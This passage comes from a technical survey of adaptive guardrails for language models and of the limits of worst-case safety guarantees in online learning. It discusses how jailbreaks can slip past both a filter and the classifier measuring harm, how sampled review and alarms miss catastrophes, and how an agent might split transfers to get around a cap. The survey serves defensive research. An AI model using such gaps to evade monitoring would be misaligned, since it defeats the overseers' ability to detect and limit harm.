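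4. It trains a new guardrail from the original base model, using the data from all rounds so far.
5. It releases the new version if the F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one.

The *F1 score* runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the guardrail catches most harmful inputs and rarely flags harmless ones. Ming and colleagues followed six updates, one for each threat below.

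| Threat | Original F1 | After its own update | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

By the end, no earlier protection had lost more than 0.6 points. The average over six general safety benchmarks rose from 85.3 to 86.8, although one dropped 4 points in the fourth round before mostly recovering. The original guardrail blocked 67% of harmless role-play prompts. The update for the role-play threat reduced this to 1.7%, and the guardrail still caught about 98% of harmful prompts.

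An update takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 by hand. If a system receives 100 harmful gambling requests a day for 60 days, the original guardrail, which catches 43% of them, would let about 3,400 through. If an updated version that catches 99% replaces it after 16 hours, about 100 would get through in total.

The real delay is longer, because those 16 hours start when staff begin confirming the threat and exclude the release review. Sangfor's system also failed on one of the 15 threats, a jailbreak in a language with little training data, so staff took over. The release rule compares each version only with the one before, so an old protection could lose 5 points in every round and still pass, though that did not happen in these six rounds.

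Automatic detection of new threats is harder. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) adapts when a prompt looks unlike its training data, and in its evaluation it retained earlier protections across ten successive jailbreak types. In Ming and colleagues' comparison, it scored only 18.8 on territorial misinformation, because those prompts looked ordinary and never triggered an update.

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) turns reports of a guardrail's wrong decisions into short written rules and adds the relevant ones to the guardrail's instructions, leaving its weights unchanged. It adds a general rule only if a cautious estimate of the rule's reliability is high enough. If that estimate is the 10% quantile, for example, a rule with no contradictions gets 0.32 after one confirmation and 0.90 after 20.

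In simulated deployments of LiSA on three benchmarks, the average F1 score rose from 0.818 to 0.962. When 20% of the reports were wrong, it reached 0.917 with the reliability check and 0.854 without it. The correct decisions never changed during these tests, so the tests show that LiSA can learn an unknown limit, but not whether it can follow one that moves. LiSA weights all confirmations equally when it estimates reliability, so a rule with 20 confirmations would need 20 contradictions before its average estimated reliability fell to one-half.

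### Retraining the model itself

Wu and colleagues' PolicyAlign retrains a language model directly from the text of a new policy. A stronger model first writes requests that would violate the policy. The original model then answers them without being given the policy, and training shifts its word choices toward those of a copy that is given it. The method concentrates on requests where the policy changes the model's behavior most.

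The table compares this with putting the policy in the model's instructions. "Attacks" is the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over four benchmarks, and "answered" is the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered fully.

| Model | Attacks: original | Attacks: policy in instructions | Attacks: PolicyAlign | Answered: original | Answered: policy in instructions | Answered: PolicyAlign |
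|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 19.3 | 8.2 | 4.7 | 92.0 | 68.8 | 90.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 31.5 | 19.3 | 7.0 | 94.4 | 85.2 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 23.9 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 96.4 | 82.4 | 90.4 |

Retraining made all three models safer than instructions did, and it reduced their usefulness less. It still made them refuse 2 to 6 more harmless requests per hundred. Their average scores on general knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same.

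Wu and colleagues tested single updates and left successive ones to future work. Repeated training is risky because later training can weaken a model's safety even if the new data is harmless, as *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) points out. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) regards this as a structural property of fine-tuning and proposes choosing training examples more carefully. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) restarts training from the initial model with all accumulated data, as Sangfor's system does, but notes that staying robust over long training cycles needs further work.

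Accumulating data works best when limits only tighten. If a law later permits something that an earlier one banned, the model still learns to refuse it from the old examples until someone removes them. Such a system stays safe but becomes needlessly strict, like the agent that never exceeds the lowest limit it has seen.

### Agents that take the limit as an input

In reinforcement learning, a policy can take the current cost limit as an input, so changing the limit immediately changes the agent's behavior. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) evaluated this idea on 38 simulated tasks. With cost limits of 10 or 20, depending on the task, the better of its two versions stayed within the limit in 28 tasks. When the limits were halved, it stayed within them in only 18.

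The cost an agent incurs can differ from the limit it was given. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes this gap and adds a cost penalty during training. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains agents to adapt to new tasks from recent experience, without changing their weights, and to act more cautiously when the user sets a smaller cost budget. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding* gives such an agent a filter that makes actions less likely if their predicted future cost is too high for the remaining budget.

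All of these methods handle a change in how much cost the operator allows, which is a different problem from a change in what counts as a cost. If a robot's cost is the number of collisions, a smaller budget makes it collide less, but the operator can't use the budget to mark a new area as off limits. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) addresses this by separating what the agent has learned about the consequences of its actions from the costs of those consequences. When the costs change, the method updates a single matrix instead of the whole network.

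### Which methods come with a bound?

None of these adaptive methods for language models has a proven bound on both regret and cumulative violation when the safety limit drifts. Kim and colleagues state that their reliability check doesn't guarantee that the guardrail as a whole decides correctly. For simulated agents, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) moves the safe set according to predicted changes, but its protection depends on detecting and predicting those changes accurately enough.

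Some filters have narrower guarantees. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) intervenes while a model is writing if the estimated probability of a safe ending falls below a threshold $c$. Suppose the estimates are exact and a share $p$ of the unfiltered replies to a prompt is safe, with $c < p$. The probability of interfering with a reply that would have been safe is then at most

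$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p},$$

or about 5% for $c = 0.5$ and $p = 0.95$. This limits the loss of usefulness, but it doesn't bound violations after the limit has moved.

Conformal methods, such as the one in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025), target a long-run error rate even against an adversary. *Online LLM Selection via Constrained Bandits with Time-Varying Demand* (2026) is the closest match to the theory. Its method chooses among language models and aims for sublinear regret and a vanishing average violation, but its constraints concern resources rather than safety, and it measures only net violation.

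## Where do worst-case guarantees break down for AI systems?

Even if an AI agent had the kind of proven bound that current safeguards lack, and the bound held exactly, the agent could still produce outcomes that no operator would call safe. In the autonomy example, a bound of $\sqrt{T}$ only limits the cumulative violation to 100 over 10,000 rounds.

### Two histories with the same total

Suppose an AI controller sets a patient's hourly dose of a drug, and $g_t$ is the dose minus the safe maximum, in milligrams. An excess of 0.01 has no noticeable effect, but an excess of 10 is fatal.

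- One controller exceeds the maximum by 0.01 in each of 1,000 hours.
- Another exceeds it by 10 in a single hour and is otherwise safe.

Both have a cumulative violation of 10. If 10 milligrams is the largest possible excess and the operator rescales it to 1, a bound of $\sqrt{T}$ permits about 32 fatal doses in 1,000 hours. Even the constant bound for projection in one dimension, $GD$, permits one. A bound can rule out every catastrophe only if it is smaller than the violation one catastrophe causes, and slow growth in $T$ doesn't make it that small.

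Weighting violations by severity, for example by making $g_t$ rise 1,000 times as steeply at dangerous doses, separates the two histories, but the violation bounds still allow about the same number of catastrophes. The bounds are proportional to $G$, which also rises 1,000-fold, so they grow as much as the measured size of each catastrophe. The regret bound becomes 1,000 times weaker if it uses the same $G$. Severity weights are still useful for setting which breaches an algorithm should avoid first, provided someone can rank the harms before they occur.

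A pump that physically can't deliver 10 milligrams too much gives a stronger guarantee, because it removes the fatal actions from $X$. But the operator must know in advance which actions are fatal.

### Units, constants and short horizons

Sinha and Vaze scale their constraint functions to lie between 0 and 1. If the worst possible incident costs \$100 million and an ordinary breach costs \$100, the ordinary breach counts as 0.000001 after scaling. A system that commits one ordinary breach in every round for a million rounds has a total violation of 1, far below the bound of $\sqrt{T} = 1{,}000$, which is equivalent to \$100 billion. If the operator instead caps every violation at \$100 to make ordinary breaches visible, the worst incident counts no more than an ordinary one.

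The order of a bound can also be a poor guide to its size. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Memory and Predictions* (Abdullah, Iosifidis and colleagues, 2026) studies constraints that depend on several recent actions. For short memories, its bound on violations over $T$ rounds is of order $T^{3/4}$, which eventually exceeds an earlier bound of order $T^{2/3}\log^2 T$. Ignoring constants, however, the newer bound is smaller for every horizon from 3 to $10^{49}$ rounds. At a million rounds, it is about 32,000, compared with 1.9 million for the earlier bound.

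Worst-case guarantees also weaken as the dimension $d$ grows. *Nested Convex-Body Chasing for Online Optimization with Evolving Feasible Sets* (Sarkar and Chakrabartty, 2026) reports that earlier analyses of projection include a factor of order $d^{d/2}$, which is 100,000 in ten dimensions. The paper's method keeps a point that satisfies all the limits seen so far and plays it one round late. A chasing algorithm moves this point as little as possible until a test shows that the losses have become too high, and the method then jumps to a better point. This reduces the factor to order $\sqrt{d\log(1+d)}$, or about 5 in ten dimensions.

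For a model with a billion weights, even the improved factor is about 144,000. The bound on total violation is this factor times $\sqrt{T}$, so it allows a maximal violation in every round for about the first 20 billion rounds. The penalty method of Sinha and Vaze has no such factor, but its bound depends on $G$ and $D$, which may be very large for a big network.

Many deployment decisions also happen too rarely for these bounds to be useful. If each round is a monthly release, there are 120 rounds in ten years. The two-dimensional bound of Balasundaram and colleagues, $4GD\,T^{1/3}$, then permits about 20 maximal violations, or two a year. For up to eight rounds, it permits a maximal violation in every round.

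### When a mistake can't be undone

Averages are especially misleading if one failure ends the deployment. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in round $t$ is $0.01/\sqrt{t}$. The average over a million rounds is 0.00002, and it tends to zero as the deployment gets longer. But the chances add up to about 20, so the probability of completing all million rounds without a catastrophe is about two in a billion.

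*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round instead of adding them. If $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round $t$, given that none has happened yet, then the chance of surviving the whole deployment is $\prod_t \mu_t$. In each round, the agent sees an input and may ask a mentor, who shows it what to do. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's own, and the aim is to bring this difference to zero.

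They prove that this is impossible in general if the agent asks in a vanishing share of rounds. A version of their construction has a million rounds, with inputs drawn evenly from the range 0 to 1:

1. Divide the range into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a risk of up to 0.00005.
2. Asking about one section gives no information about the others. An agent that asks 1,000 times must guess in at least 9,000 sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong.
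3. A wrong action has an average risk of 0.000025, so the risks add up to about 11.

The agent's chance of survival is then about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would have survived for certain.

Human review can still give a guarantee under further assumptions. Plaut and colleagues assume that the human mentor's rule comes from a class that an ordinary online learner could learn, and that an action the mentor recommends for one input is nearly as safe for similar inputs. Their agent asks the mentor at random times and whenever an input is unlike those it has already asked about. If $n$ numbers describe each input, the agent asks on the order of $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ questions over $T$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, this is about 100,000 questions when $n = 1$ and 720,000 when $n = 10$.

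The bound on the added risk of catastrophe is of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T$. Ignoring constants, for $n = 10$ it falls below 1 only after about $10^{42}$ rounds. The bound also requires a mentor that is safe almost all the time, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications without one.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that must also earn a high reward. Its "Heaven or Hell" problem illustrates the basic difficulty. One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to know in advance which is which. A guarantee is therefore possible only if errors are recoverable or the agent has prior knowledge or outside help.

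### Neural network weights

Convexity fails for neural networks in a very simple way. Consider a filter that computes a risk score from one number $x$, using two hidden units:

$$a_1\max\{0, w_1x\} + a_2\max\{0, w_2x\}.$$

With $w = (1,-1)$ and $a = (1,-1)$, the score equals $x$. Swapping the two units gives $w = (-1,1)$ and $a = (-1,1)$, and the score is still $x$. The average of these two settings has all weights equal to zero, so every score is zero. If the limit requires a harmful request with $x = 1$ to score at least 0.5, both settings are safe but their average isn't.

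The set of safe weights is therefore not convex, so the proofs no longer apply. This includes Supantha and Sinha's extension, which allows non-convex functions but still requires convex safe sets. Gradient methods may still work, as they did in Sinha and Vaze's fraud experiment.

The best way to keep a worst-case guarantee is to freeze the network and learn only a threshold for its score. The threshold is a single number, and its safe values form an interval, which is convex. This works only if the frozen network continues to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

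Worst-case guarantees also require that harm not jump at the threshold. Suppose attackers send 100 copies of one jailbreak per round, all with the same score, and rephrase it each round so that the score falls by 0.001. A filter that always moves its threshold just below the latest score is off by only 0.001, yet it lets through all 100 copies in every round. If the filter instead starts at 0.3 and lowers its threshold by at least 0.05 after each failure, at most six rounds can fail, as long as a threshold of zero is safe. However, it then blocks more harmless requests.

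Many permissions are yes-or-no choices, such as whether an agent may delete files. An operator can make such a choice convex by letting the agent pick at random and treating the probability as the action. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* notes that a deterministic learner can't achieve sublinear regret in this kind of problem against an adversary that reacts to past choices. But with randomization, the operator has to accept a guarantee that holds only on average over the agent's random choices. An agent that deletes a file with probability 0.001 has a small expected violation in every round and still deletes about ten files in 10,000 rounds.

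### Harm that is unbounded, unseen or redefined

The algorithm of Yu and colleagues takes the largest slope and the largest possible constraint value as inputs. An operator may know these for a filter threshold, but rarely for the harm that an agent with new tools could do. One reasonable response is to cap the consequences from outside, for example by limiting how much money the agent can move in one round. This assumes that the agent can't get around the cap, either directly or by splitting one large transfer into many small ones.

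The theory also requires some measurement of harm after each round. If only one in ten harmful events is reported, at random, a recorded violation of 1,000 corresponds to an actual violation of about 10,000. The problem is worse if a jailbreak gets past both the filter and the classifier that measures harm, because the recorded violation is then zero and a penalty method does not become more cautious. Aggarwal's method for noisy readings doesn't solve this, because it relies on errors canceling out on average.

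Reviewing a random sample by hand corrects this bias if the reviewers can recognize harm from what they see. With a 1% sample, multiplying the harm found by 100 gives the right total on average. But the sample has a 99% chance of missing a single catastrophe and a 61% chance of missing every one of 50 harmful replies.

Safety margins rely on a known drift rate, and Hamoud and colleagues acknowledge that a large, abrupt change can make safety impossible to guarantee. If a new jailbreak could lower the safe threshold from 0.8 to 0.1 overnight, a filter with a sufficient margin would have to stay at 0.1 all the time.

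An operator could use a smaller margin and pause the system when a shift is detected. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is normally harmful, and the monitor raises an alarm after five harmful replies within 1,000 requests. In normal operation, about one in 270 windows of 1,000 requests would trigger a false alarm. If a jailbreak raises the rate to one in 100, the alarm comes after about 500 requests, when five harmful replies have already gone out. That may be acceptable for minor harms, but the alarm is useless if even the first failure must be prevented. Pausing in time requires a warning sign that appears before the harm and a safe way to pause.

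A regulator's guidance or a court ruling may also change the definition of harm for earlier rounds. The theory lets $g_t$ differ in every round, but it treats the function revealed after round $t$ as final. Suppose a provider records no violations in 10,000 rounds, but under later guidance 2% of those rounds are violations of 0.5 each. The total violation rises from 0 to 100, though the algorithm chose its actions in all those rounds without this feedback.

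If the provider's logs contain the information the new definition needs, the provider can recalculate the old constraint functions and treat the revision as late feedback. The delay then weakens the guarantee, as it does for late incident reports. This also requires a limit on how long a verdict can remain open to revision.

### Adversaries who respond

Ordinary regret asks what the comparator would have lost against the losses and limits that actually occurred. If those depend on the agent's earlier actions, the comparison no longer describes anything that could have happened. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, therefore propose *policy regret*. They write the loss in round $t$ as a function of all the actions so far. Against a constant action $u$, the two measures are

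$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t) - f_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},u)\big],$$
$$\text{policy: } \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t) - f_t(u,\dots,u)\big].$$

In the policy version, the adversary responds to a history in which the learner had played $u$ from the start.

The difference can be large in the autonomy example. Suppose the limit stays at 0.5 unless the agent exceeds it, after which the operator permanently lowers it to 0.1. An agent plays 0.6 in the first round and 0.1 in the remaining 9,999. Its total violation is only 0.1. The best common safe action for the limits that occurred is 0.1, so the agent's ordinary regret is −0.5. But an agent that always played 0.5 would have kept the limit at 0.5 and lost about 4,000 less. The first agent's policy regret is therefore about 4,000, which neither total violation nor ordinary regret reflects.

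Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can lower its ordinary regret by provoking conditions in which every action performs badly. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary.

No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary. The proof by Arora and colleagues uses only the first action. Let $y$ be an action that the learner plays in the first round with positive probability $p$. The adversary sets every later loss to 1 if the learner played $y$ and to 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss is about $pT$, while any other constant action would have lost nothing. Its ordinary regret is zero, because after the first round all actions have the same loss. The "Heaven or Hell" problem has the same structure. An agent that has entered Hell does as well as any agent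 could from there, so it succeeds by a measure that takes its past as given.

Guarantees become possible again if the adversary's memory is limited to the last $m$ actions. The learner plays each action for a batch of rounds longer than $m$, so that most of the batch shows how the adversary responds to that action alone. If the underlying algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, the policy regret is of order $T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds and $m = 10$, batches of about 460 rounds bound the policy regret at about 44,000, ignoring the algorithm's own constant. The drawback for a safety limit is that if the chosen action is unsafe, the system repeats it about 460 times.

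Abdullah and colleagues don't use batches, and their result covers limits as well as losses. They compare the learner with a single action played in every round, and each round's loss and limit depend on the last $m$ actions, so their regret is a form of policy regret. It is of order $m^{3/2}\sqrt{T\log T}$, or about 0.12 per round for the same values. With a memory of 100 rounds, the bound is uninformative. The loss and limit functions must be convex, and the learner must see in full how each one depends on past actions.

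Two other results relax the restriction on memory:

- Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, reaches policy regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, if the opponent follows a fixed rule, responds smoothly to changes in the learner's policy, and has a memory that is either bounded or fades quickly. The paper names attackers who probe a system's defenses as one application, but it has no safety constraints.
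- *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) allows unlimited memory but requires the adversary's total reaction to stay within order $\sqrt{T}$.

These conditions don't hold for some of the most important attacks. A published jailbreak stays public, so one early weakness can affect every later round. A small change to a filter can also open a loophole that greatly changes what attackers do.

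Some violation bounds, including those of Supantha and Sinha and of Sarkar and Chakrabartty, hold against adaptive adversaries. They count the violations that actually occurred, so they need no assumption about what would have happened if the system had behaved differently. For the same reason, they don't show whether other behavior would have attracted fewer attacks.

### "Always refuse" as the common safe action

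Most of the guarantees in this field need an action that is safe in every round, a requirement Yu and colleagues call "rather restrictive". For many AI systems, refusal seems to meet it ($x = 0$ in the autonomy example). But refusal may be the only action that does, because a single strict round can rule out all the others.

Suppose the limit is 0.8 in 9,999 rounds and 0 in one round. The only action that is safe in every round is then 0, which has a total loss of 10,000. No action has a loss above 1 per round, so every agent has zero or negative regret, including one that picks its autonomy level at random. An agent that chose the best safe action in each round would have a total loss of about 2,001. Low static regret is therefore no evidence that an agent is useful, and an agent that always refuses meets both the safety and regret guarantees.

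This problem gets worse as deployments get longer. If each round has a one-in-1,000 chance of requiring refusal, the probability that none of 10,000 rounds requires it is about 1 in 22,000. Castiglioni and colleagues' guarantee of a fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the optimal reward doesn't help either, because one round with a limit of 0 reduces the margin $\rho$, and therefore the fraction, to zero.

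Dynamic regret is a better benchmark if strict rounds are rare. A comparator that drops from 0.8 to 0 for one round and then returns has a path length of 1.6. Ignoring constants, Supantha and Sinha's regret bound against it is $\sqrt{(1+1.6)\,T}$, or about 160, so an agent that meets the bound must have a loss close to 2,001. The bound requires the agent to see the whole safe set after each round. If the limit dropped to 0 in every tenth round, the path length would be about 1,600 and the bound about 4,000, which is larger than the comparator's own loss.

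Sinha and Vaze also extend their results to comparators that may exceed the limits by up to a fixed total amount. With an allowance of 0.8, the comparator in this example could stay at 0.8 throughout. But the operator must then be willing to excuse that violation, which makes no sense if the request in the one strict round was for help with a weapon.

A third option is to compare the agent with a fixed rule, such as "refuse requests of this kind and answer the rest". Plaut, Zhu and Russell, for example, compare their agent with a mentor's policy. A rule can be safe in every round without always refusing, but only if the system can recognize the strict rounds before it acts.

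### When refusing or stopping is unsafe

Refusal is safe under every possible safe set only if doing nothing never causes harm. A self-driving car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash, and a medical assistant that refuses to answer questions about an overdose may delay treatment. Pausing a security monitor leaves the network unprotected.

In the theory, $g_t(0)$ is positive in such cases. Suppose one round in 100 requires an autonomy level of at least 0.6. An agent that always refuses then has a total violation of 60 after 10,000 rounds and the highest possible loss. If other rounds cap autonomy at 0.4 and the agent can't tell the two kinds apart in advance, no single action is safe in every round, and the earlier coin-flip argument rules out sublinear violation.

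The best reply is to have the system hand control to a person instead of refusing to act. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues give the examples of a doctor who oversees AI surgeons and a backup driver in an autonomous vehicle. A handover requires a competent person who is available and can take over before the harm occurs. If a driver needs ten seconds to take control, a car moving at 30 meters per second travels 300 meters in the meantime. The car has to stay safe by itself during that time, so it must request the handover while it still has a safe way to wait.
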